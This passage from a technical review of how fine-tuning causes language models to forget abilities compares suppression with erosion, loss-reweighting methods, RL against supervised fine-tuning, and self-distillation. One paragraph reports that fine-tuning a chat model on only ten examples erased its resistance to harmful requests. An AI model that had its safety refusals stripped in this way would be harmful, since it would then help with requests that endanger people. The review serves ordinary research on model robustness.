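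| Test | Parent | Ordinary, on RTE | ProMoT, on RTE | Ordinary, on English–French | ProMoT, on English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment) | 51.8 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 32.1 | 57.1 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 49.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 50.3 |
| TriviaQA | 19.0 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| Web Questions | 13.0 | 0.1 | 13.2 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| English–German | 8.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 15.6 |
| English–Romanian | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 17.8 |
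| XSum (summaries) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| WikiLingua (summaries) | 1.3 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 18.8 | 16.6 | 21.2 | 11.7 | 20.6 |

Ordinary training on RTE cut six of the eight scores to roughly zero. The average fell by only about two points because a 30-point gain on CB, which uses nearly the same format as RTE, offset most of the loss. ProMoT kept the question-answering scores and beat the parent model on some related tasks. Training on French made the model much better at German and Romanian, and training on entailment improved its summaries, perhaps because it taught the model to stay close to the source text. With one worked example instead of four, though, the summarising gain was small, with the parent scoring 6.4 on XSum and ProMoT 7.0.

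The order of the stages matters. ProMoT trains the soft prompt first, and after training on RTE the model scored 17.6 on TriviaQA with one worked example. When Wang and colleagues trained the prompt and the model together, it scored 0.8. A fixed random prompt did no better, and using a LoRA module instead of a soft prompt in the first stage also worked poorly.

Learning the training task's format doesn't explain all of the loss. After training on French, the ProMoT model was still worse than its parent at summarising and at Web Questions. With a different parent, PaLM 8b, the average score with one worked example fell from 26.1 to 22.4 after ProMoT and to 17.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. PaLM 8b could already translate into German, and ProMoT lowered its score on that task from 23.9 to 19.3. The large gains on other languages came from a parent that could barely translate, which fits the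 pattern of base models improving where they have room to. The soft prompt may also absorb more than the format.

### Good features and a random output layer

A model can also lose accuracy when the format stays the same. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers, which choose from the same list of classes in training and testing, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. To adapt a pretrained network to new classes, engineers usually replace its output layer, or head, with one whose weights are random. The rest of the network computes features, the internal numbers from which the head calculates its answer. At first the random head gives wrong answers, and full fine-tuning reduces the error by changing the head and the features together.

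A tiny model shows the problem. Let the prediction be

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where v is the head and b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained features. Suppose that the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂ and that pretraining has already found ideal features, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The right head is then v = 1. Now start with v = 0 and train only on inputs where x₂ = 0. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, so b₂ never changes, while v and b₁ grow together until their product is 1. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant during training, which gives a final v of about 0.79 and b₁ of about 1.27. Every training input now gets the right answer, but the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 gets 0.79 instead of 1.

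Training the head alone avoids this because it finds v = 1, which is right for every input. If full fine-tuning follows, there is no error left to correct. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are nearly perfect and the test inputs include directions missing from the training data, full fine-tuning has a higher error on those inputs than training the head alone at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't help.

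They tested the idea on ten pairs of datasets, training on one kind of image and testing on a shifted kind, such as photographs after sketches. These are average accuracies in per cent:

| Method | New images like the training images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Train everything at once | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train only the head | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Train the head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

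The gap was largest on DomainNet, where training used sketches and testing used photographs, clip art and paintings. Training the whole model at once gave 55.5% accuracy, while training the head before the rest gave 80.7%. Even with the stopping point chosen on the shifted test images, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the head alone.

Measurements of the features support some steps of the explanation better than others. In one animal dataset, training the head first changed the features about a twentieth as much as training everything at once. The theory also predicts that full fine-tuning changes the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones, but the measured difference was small, with average distances of 0.0188 and 0.0167. The effect depends on good features and a real shift. On shifted images, full fine-tuning of a weaker pretrained network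 was more accurate than training the head alone, at 71% to 66%. Full fine-tuning was also more accurate, at 92.3% to 82.7%, when the test set closely matched the training set.

This explanation transfers only partly to language models. Kumar and colleagues tested models on familiar classes in new kinds of images, not on new tasks. Supervised fine-tuning of a generative language model also normally keeps the pretrained output layer, so no random head disturbs the features, and a LoRA module outputs zero at the start of training. Still, ProMoT and head-first training both fit a small component before changing the main network, so that the early, crude part of learning happens in that component. Both methods prevent damage, and neither can be used to tell whether an ability lost in ordinary fine-tuning is still in the weights.

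### Identifying the wrong task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning mostly changes which task a language model treats a prompt as asking for. As Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, describe the result, a different prompt can restore abilities that seemed lost. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, use an equation that separates identifying the task from doing it. In simplified form, with τ standing for a possible task, it is

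P(y | x) = Σ P(τ | x) × P(y | τ, x)

where the sum runs over the tasks. Suppose a parent model identifies a task correctly 90% of the time and then answers correctly 80% of the time. Its score is 72%, ignoring lucky answers. If fine-tuning lowers the 90% to 20%, the score falls to 16%, although the model is as good at the task itself as before.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues edited the models' internal activity. They first looked for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carry information about the task. To measure each head's influence, they gave the model worked examples with shuffled answers, replaced that head's output with its average from correct examples, and recorded how much the right answer's probability rose. They then added together the average outputs of the ten most influential heads to get a "function vector" for the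 task. After fine-tuning chat models on a series of other tasks, they added the parent model's function vector for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation. This raised the HellaSwag score by 7.3 points on average in one setting. Subtracting the newly trained task's vector instead raised one model's score from 39.5 to 49.1.

These edits don't retrain anything, so the recovered ability must already have been in the weights. They recover only part of the loss, though, and each reported score is the best from five candidate layers, which slightly overstates the method's effect. Another result also suggests that some of the lost ability remains in the weights. After Llama-2-7B-chat was trained on a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 58 to 47 when the prompt had no worked examples, but from 59 to 24 when it had five. Worked examples mainly show the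 model which task to do, and it had become much worse at using them.

### A thin layer over an old ability

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), by Jain, Kirk and colleagues, describes what such a change can look like inside a network. The researchers trained small transformers to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than it had a's, so a model could find the answer by counting the a's, as it already could, and adding one. The researchers call a step like this, added to an existing ability, a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and lowered accuracy on b's. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could also still read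 off the number of a's.

The researchers built that shortcut into the data, so it is a favourable case for their theory. In a more realistic second experiment, they trained small models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. One version began this retraining with twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never learned to write them. After 30 steps, 56% of the retrained model's stories had twists, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%. The control needed 3,000 steps to reach 81%.

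Fast relearning suggests that a model kept an ability, but the model may just be good at learning. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At each stage, they took a copy of the model, trained it for one epoch on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to almost 100% for copies taken during those 150 steps, and to 96% for copies taken at the end. Questions about one invented person can't teach a model another person's birthday, so the facts must still have been in the weights.

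In the same paper, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples lowered the share of harmful requests it resisted from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals brought the share back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived, because the ten refusals directly teach the model to refuse and the paper reports no control model that lacked the original safety training.

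### Hidden first, eroded later

Palit and colleagues found that a lost ability can partly return during further training on the new data alone. They trained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B. The answers for A, such as cities and employers, came from one half of the possible values, and the answers for B came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined.

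Questions about hometowns all have the same form, so the model represents them in partly similar ways. Each update that favours the new answers therefore moves the representations of the old questions in the same direction, towards B's half of the list. The model then scores wrong answers from that half above the correct answers for A, but it still represents the differences between the facts in A. Subtracting the average shift from the model's outputs removed the collapse completely and left only the slow decline. In this setting, the collapse comes from a shift shared by all the old facts, which hides them, and the slow decline comes from many small changes specific to each fact, which gradually erase them.

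A similar edit worked on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Palit and colleagues subtracted the largest single component (the top singular direction) of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of equal size did nothing. The model also recovered by itself with further training, but only when the new facts were arbitrary, such as a random employer for an invented person. When the new facts concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer, the old facts stayed hidden until the researchers made the edit. The shared pattern helped the model predict the new answers, so training never withdrew it. What helps a model generalise within its new data may therefore also keep its older knowledge hidden. (This is one small model, and the two kinds of new fact differ in other ways too.)

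Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how much later erosion can occur than hiding. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models quickly stopped generating sequences that used the omitted rules, but they could still interpret an omitted rule when it appeared in the preceding text and predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

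Suppression and erosion depend differently on the learning rate η. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a training method that changes each weight by roughly η per step. A weight pushed the same way at every step moves about ηt in t steps, while a weight pushed in random directions moves about η√t because the pushes largely cancel. Suppression follows a consistent push, so the number of steps it takes is proportional to 1/η, whereas erosion comes from accumulated random movement and takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make suppression take three times as many steps and erosion nine times as many, and the experiments at three learning rates matched this.

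The formulas also suggest that a lower learning rate is safer even when training runs longer to compensate. If the number of steps t is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, the random movement η√t is proportional to √η, so a quarter of the learning rate with four times the steps gives half the drift. There is still little evidence for this at larger scale. In fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the two timescales separated only in limited cases.

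### Evidence that more than access is lost

Some findings limit the claim that fine-tuning leaves old abilities intact. Jain and colleagues found that a higher learning rate sometimes reduced what a probe could recover. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares ways of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. The model learned the task faster with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning did more damage to the parent model's circuits, the groups of attention heads that work together on a task. This damage is hard to explain if fine-tuning only adds a thin wrapper.

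In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a vision model's accuracy on its first task fell from 54.8% to zero after training on later tasks. Training a new output layer on the first task's data, with the rest of the network frozen, brought accuracy back to about 41%, or 75.7% of the original. So most of the useful information was still in the network, but its final features no longer supported the original accuracy. Readouts from earlier layers were more accurate than one from the whole network.

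*Forget About It* (2025) describes two models, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on one language task after another. After 2,000 steps, their loss on the first task was of the same order of magnitude as that of a model that had never trained on it. This comparison uses only the models' outputs, so it can't show whether the ability was erased or only suppressed.

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani et al., 2025) compared medical language models with the models they were fine-tuned from. Mostly the same neurons were active in both, and the weights were very similar. Abilities can still be lost despite this similarity, because a small change in the right place can do a lot of harm. In the same study, switching off the most important 1% of the neurons identified for medical text lowered medical performance by 20% on average.

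*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Training can shrink the share of a network's capacity that represents a feature, which corresponds to erosion, or it can leave the feature unchanged and misalign the later layers that read it, which corresponds to suppression. Both can happen in the same network.

### Telling an erased ability from a suppressed one

A low score on an old task can't distinguish the two, because it looks the same either way. Three kinds of test can help.

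| Test | Sign that the ability survives | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt, or edit the model's activity or weights | The score rises without any training | If nothing works, the right prompt or edit may still exist |
| Train a linear probe on the frozen network | The probe does about as well as on the parent, and better than on a model that never had the ability | The probe learns from old-task labels, so its score means little without that second comparison |
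| Retrain briefly on old examples | The model relearns much faster than one that never had the ability, or recovers facts absent from the retraining data | General skill can also make relearning fast |

The most convincing evidence that knowledge survived fine-tuning is that the model recovers facts absent from the retraining data, since it must already have stored them. Erasure is harder to establish, because probes and relearning can both miss an ability that is still there. The case for erasure is strongest when both do no better than on a model that never had the ability.

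Which repairs are worth trying depends on whether fine-tuning has suppressed an ability or eroded it. If the ability is only suppressed, a better prompt, a removable format component, a few old examples or a small edit to the weights may bring it back. If the weights have lost it, the options are to teach it again or return to the parent model. SFT-as-context, a method from Tang and colleagues, works in either case because the untouched parent revises the fine-tuned model's reply. Preventing erosion means limiting how far the weights move during training. Luo and colleagues could delay or stop erosion by penalising distance from the pretrained weights, while ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could bring it on sooner. Neither changed how quickly the model first stopped using the deleted rules, so a method that prevents erosion may do nothing about suppression.

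How easily a model recovers a lost ability also depends on how long it has been fine-tuned. Luo and colleagues trained a small model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that step. When the researchers put French back into the training data before the deterioration, the model recovered the language immediately, but relearning was much harder afterward.

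## Can the way of fine-tuning itself prevent the loss?

Changing how a model trains can prevent much of the loss without running a second model or storing old data. Most of the methods rest on the idea that the damage comes from pushing the model towards tokens to which it gives a low probability. Developers can take smaller update steps, give unlikely tokens less weight, or train the model on answers it wrote itself. None of these methods removes the loss in every case, and several lower the score on the target task.

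### Why an unlikely token pulls hardest

Supervised fine-tuning lowers −log p for every token in a supplied answer, where p is the probability that the model gives that token. The model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The slope of the loss with respect to the supplied token's logit is −(1 − p), so the upward push on that logit is 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 0.99, about ten times as strong, when p = 0.01.

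A few tokens to which the model gives a low probability can dominate an update. Suppose an answer has 95 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and five with a probability of 0.01. If each token's pull on the update is one minus its probability, the five hard tokens supply 84% of the total pull. Real training data can look much like this. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that six models gave to the tokens in the worked solutions of MedCalc, the set of medical calculations. The median probabilities were high, although the models did badly at the task. The few hard tokens came either from missing knowledge, such as a factor for converting drug doses, or from a style of writing unlike the model's own.

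Because all tokens share the same weights, a large gradient from one token can move the probabilities of others in the wrong direction. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measured this in reinforcement learning. Among tokens that already had a probability above 0.75 and that a training step should have made more likely, slightly fewer than half became more likely.

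### Smaller steps

Lin and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, a lower learning rate, on two target tasks at which the parent models were weak. MedCalc has 10,100 training examples with worked reasoning. ESCI has 49,000 pairs of a shopping query and a product, and the model must classify the product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. Lin and colleagues trained each model for 20 epochs and kept the version that did best on the target task. They then averaged its scores on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test, leaving out tests on which the parent had scored below 50%.

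The table gives averages over three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, trained on MedCalc, in per cent.

| Method | MedCalc, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Penalty on distance from the parent's weights | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| FLOW (less weight on whole examples that the parent finds hard) | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
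| TALR (less weight on hard tokens) | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Wise-FT (average of the parent's and the fine-tuned weights) | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |

Cutting the learning rate to a fifth lowered standard fine-tuning's MedCalc score by 2.4 points but prevented a 31.2-point loss in general performance. No other change in the table had as good a trade-off. Many earlier studies that reported severe losses used rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵, so Lin and colleagues suspect that aggressive training explains part of those losses.

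They also derive a bound that points the same way:

ΔL(P₁) ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here ΔL(P₁) is the rise in the model's average loss on general text, Δ is the improvement on the new task, fixed in advance, and λ is the size of each training step, which falls with the learning rate. The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. For the same improvement, smaller steps lower the upper bound on ΔL(P₁), but not to zero, because the term k₁Δ remains however small λ becomes. The actual rise may be smaller than the bound. The proof replaces fine-tuning with a simpler process that moves the model's probabilities part of the way towards the new data at each step, and it assumes that the parent model already handles the general text well.

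According to a companion result, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of low-probability tokens per example. An answer with a quarter as many low-probability tokens should therefore tolerate steps twice as large. This agrees with one result on ESCI, where models trained to print only the label did about as well at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ as at 10⁻⁶. These results don't justify label-only training in general, because it can cause the format specialisation that Wang and colleagues found.

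### Was LoRA undertrained?

LoRA has the worst results in the table, but it probably never learned the task. Its MedCalc score still rose when the learning rate was increased fivefold, and even then it was less than half that of standard fine-tuning. LoRA is expected to learn more slowly at the same learning rate. In full fine-tuning, each Adam step changes the weight matrix W directly, by roughly the learning rate. In LoRA, each step changes A and B instead, and since B starts at zero and A's entries are small, the product BA grows much more slowly. People therefore usually set a far higher learning rate for LoRA, and a fair comparison would have tuned it separately.

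The general score is also suspect. Gemma3-4B with LoRA scored the same 12.41% at both learning rates, while its MedCalc score rose from 22.3% to 38.6%. A fault in that run or its scoring seems more likely than forgetting. Without Gemma, LoRA's general average is 67.4% at the lower rate and 66.2% at the higher one, compared with 70.2% and 43.8% for standard fine-tuning. So LoRA did protect the other two models at the higher rate, but they had learned little and would therefore be expected to forget little.

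### Less weight on hard tokens

Both constants in Lin's bound grow with the size of the updates on hard tokens. Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR) shrinks those updates by multiplying each token's loss by

w = p^(1/τ)

where p is the token's current probability and τ is a temperature that the method resets for every batch, using the median loss of the batch's examples. With τ = 0.5, a token at p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and a token at p = 0.01 gets 0.0001, which a floor raises to 0.01. Multiplying by the pulls calculated earlier gives 0.081 for the easy token and 0.0099 for the hard one, so the easy token now pulls about eight times as hard. Hard tokens still move a little, and their weights rise as the model learns them. The adjustable τ matters a great deal. With τ fixed at 1, Qwen3-4B never got above 21.7% on MedCalc at the higher rate, compared with 58.3% when τ could change.

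TALR helped most where standard fine-tuning did the most harm. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, it preserved 12.1 more points of general performance than standard fine-tuning and scored 1.7 points lower on MedCalc. At 10⁻⁶, it preserved only 2.5 more points and scored 3.3 lower on MedCalc, and for Qwen3-4B it preserved 0.4 more points and scored 6.0 lower. A developer who can use the lower rate may not need TALR, since standard fine-tuning at 10⁻⁶ kept far more general performance than TALR at 5 × 10⁻⁶, with nearly the same MedCalc score.

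### Confident conflicts

A model may give a training token low probability because it is unsure and spreads its probability over many tokens, or because it is nearly certain of a different token. The usual way to distinguish these cases is entropy, −Σ P(v) log P(v) summed over the vocabulary, which is high in the first case and low in the second. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a training token a confident conflict when both its probability and the entropy are low. Its example is a picture that the model would describe as a ball but the training data labels a "truncated icosahedron".

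In both cases, if the model gives the supplied token a probability of 0.01, training pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 0.99. It pushes each other token's logit down with a strength equal to that token's probability, which is 0.99 if one token holds all the remaining probability and 0.01 if 99 tokens share it equally. In a confident conflict, training therefore has to overturn one strong preference, which other tasks may rely on.

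To test the idea, Diao and colleagues ignored the training loss on tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated the decline in general ability in a model fine-tuned for mathematics. This is good evidence that these tokens cause much of the decline, but some of them also help the model learn the task. A related filter, which dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, left Qwen3-4B with an average mathematics score of 65.6%, below its 68.3% before fine-tuning.

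Their method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), reduces the weight of such tokens without dropping them. It multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's predictions over its 20 most likely tokens, divided by ln 20 so that the weight runs from 0 to 1. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the weight is about 0.02. The table compares EAFT with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The general score averages a knowledge test (MMLU), IFEval and a Chinese test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

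| Model and target task | Target: parent | Target: SFT | Target: EAFT | General: parent | General: SFT | General: EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 |
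| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |

EAFT worked best on the 32-billion-parameter model, where it kept 21.7 of the 22.7 points gained in mathematics and cut the loss in general performance from 3.2 points to 1.1. On tool use, it gained 0.3 points and lost 3.6, so most users would be better off with the original model.

TALR did poorly in the same tests. It lost 4.9, 4.9 and 5.1 points of general performance on the three mathematics models, where standard fine-tuning lost 4.6, 3.2 and 6.0. Diao and colleagues attribute this to using probability alone, which does not distinguish a model that is unsure from one that is confident in a different answer. That may be right, but TALR did much better in Lin's experiments, and new methods often get their best results in their inventors' own tests.

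EAFT suppresses confident conflicts by design, so it also suppresses corrections when the parent is confidently wrong or a fact has changed.

A simpler approach limits how much any one token's probability can change in an update. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (ICML 2026) reports that this reduced forgetting on tasks outside the training data by 11.54% compared with standard fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the clipped models also did 7.09% better on agent tests. This second gain suggests that they had kept more of their ability to explore, which reinforcement learning depends on.

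### Training on the model's own answers

Confident conflicts hardly arise if the model writes its own training answers, because it mostly writes tokens it already considers likely. Researchers call this on-policy training. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model answers a question several times, a checker scores the answers, and training makes the better ones likelier. The loss is

L = −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)]

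where π is the model, y is an answer drawn from it, and A is the answer's reward compared with that of other answers to the same question x. Supervised fine-tuning has the same log term, but its answers come from outside and all count equally.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at the positions in a text where RL had changed a model's predictions most. Only about 5% of the tokens that the trained model ranked first at these positions had a probability below 0.01 before RL, and almost none did under a second training recipe. RL mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the parent model.

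In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), the best-known comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to combine four card values to make 24 and to follow written directions past landmarks. They then changed one thing about each task. Both methods started from the same briefly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. Scores are in per cent.

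| Task | Change at test time | Start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | J, Q and K count 11, 12 and 13, not 10 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as images | The same | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Cards, as images | Red suits, not black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation, as text | "Left" and "right", not compass directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, as images | The same | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
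| Navigation, as images | Cities worldwide, not New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved every score and supervised fine-tuning lowered every one, but the size of the RL gains varied a lot. On the cards with new values, RL added only 3 or 4 points, and most of the gap between the two methods comes from the sharp drop in the supervised models' scores. The scores in the last row match 3, 14 and 2 out of 18, so that test may have very few routes. A checker also told the model when it was wrong and let it try again, and the RL gain on the new card rule was much smaller without those retries. It was 5.99 points with ten attempts and 0.48 with one.

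These are new rules for a familiar task, so they are less "unseen" than a new kind of task would be. RL also failed in every run that started from the original Llama model with no supervised training first, because the model's answers rambled so much that there was nothing to reward. After too much supervised training, RL could not recover performance on the new rule.

### Is the advantage in the method or in the data?

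Ren and colleagues point out that Chu's supervised models were trained without long reasoning. Those models were also trained on far fewer answers than is usual under RL. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the comparison fairer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on math problems and tested it on twelve other tasks, including science and planning. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

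Their first supervised models were trained on one correct answer per question and did worse than that. Training on answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, gave weaker transfer than training on answers from the RL-trained model itself. The difference was extreme on MMLU-Pro, where the parent scored 9.2, the RL model 45.7, the model trained on the RL model's answers 19.4, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers 1.1. A stronger model can evidently be a worse teacher, probably because its answers are further from what the student would write.

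Hou and colleagues then gave supervised fine-tuning as many answers as RL had seen. RL had generated eight answers per question, some of them wrong. Training on about 39,000 correct answers brought supervised fine-tuning close to RL, and adding about 98,000 wrong ones made it match RL. Wrong answers can help because an answer with a wrong result can still contain many good steps. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B beat RL. The larger sets also covered more of the unusual solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and solved more problems with them on the other tasks.

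So supervised fine-tuning can transfer as well as RL, given the right data. But most of the best data came from a model that had already gone through RL, so a developer would have to run RL first to get it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap between the two methods to data, in vision-language models, and proposes filtering the training examples to close it.

### Distance from the parent

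Hou and colleagues measured what base models gain, while *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured what instruction-tuned models lose. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using RL and supervised fine-tuning with dozens of settings for each, and compared models that did equally well on the new task. RL left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains brought large losses. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

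The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the method. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the parent and the fine-tuned model on the new task's inputs:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

where π₀ is the parent, π is the fine-tuned model, and the sum runs over possible answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. In a small image experiment it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and in the language models for 71%. In the image experiment, changes in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%. Distance in behaviour was a much better guide there than distance in weights, which many older remedies try to limit.

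That image experiment shows why two equally good solutions can differ so much. The network could output any even digit for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one. Suppose that, for a handwritten 4, the parent gives a probability of 0.6 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.3 to odd digits. Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.86 to "4" and 0.14 to "8". This solution is perfectly accurate and lies −ln 0.7 = 0.36 from the parent. Always answering "8", as a different set of labels might teach, is just as accurate but lies −ln 0.1 = 2.3 away. (These figures use the divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.) Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, RL converges on the perfect solution nearest the parent, while supervised fine-tuning converges on whatever distribution its labels define.

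Two further tests support this account:

- When the researchers worked out the nearest perfect labels for the digit task and trained on those, supervised fine-tuning forgot less than RL.
- They compared four methods on science questions, to separate training on the model's own answers from training on wrong answers as negative examples. Both on-policy methods forgot little, with or without negative examples. Both methods that used outside answers forgot more.

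The evidence is mixed on whether penalizing distance prevents forgetting, as one would expect if distance caused it. Lin and colleagues added a weak KL penalty to fine-tuning on MedCalc and saw almost no difference. In Diao's tests, a KL penalty reduced Qwen3-4B's loss of general ability from 4.6 points to 1.5. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it lowered the mathematics score by 12.9 points, and the loss of general ability was still larger than with standard training. A penalty slows the model's movement toward distant labels but doesn't supply closer ones. *RL's Razor* leaves open why a larger shift on the new task harms old ones.

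### Self-distillation

RL needs a checker that can score answers, and for many tasks there are only examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn examples into on-policy training with a method called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The same model plays two parts:

1. The teacher receives the question together with an expert's answer, and a request to answer in its own words.
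2. The student receives only the question, and writes an answer.
3. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student thus learns from a version of itself that sees the expert's answer. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with the expert's answer in its prompt. The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the prompt contained a solution, but the researchers read 50 of the teacher's responses and found sound reasoning in all of them. The teacher was also much closer to the parent, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the expert answers.

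SDFT beat standard fine-tuning on new tasks in science questions, tool use and medicine, and it lost much less on older benchmarks, though some loss remained. When a model learned all three skills in turn with SDFT, it kept the earlier ones, while with standard fine-tuning it lost each skill as training on the next began. A model was also taught facts about natural disasters of 2025 from question–answer pairs, then tested on indirect questions, which needed those facts but didn't ask for them directly. It answered 80% of them after standard fine-tuning and 98% after SDFT.

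SDFT also kept a reasoning model's responses from shortening as much. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% on medical questions before fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers without reasoning cut this to 23.5% and shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300. SDFT raised the score to 43.7% and kept the responses at about 4,200 tokens.

To test whether the good teacher alone explains SDFT's advantage, the researchers also trained the student on answers that the teacher had written in advance. This beat ordinary fine-tuning on tool use but fell short of SDFT, so training on the student's own answers also helps. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical comparison, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning for learning a single task. This conflicts with SDFT's better scores on new tasks, and the theory's simplifying assumptions may explain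 the discrepancy.

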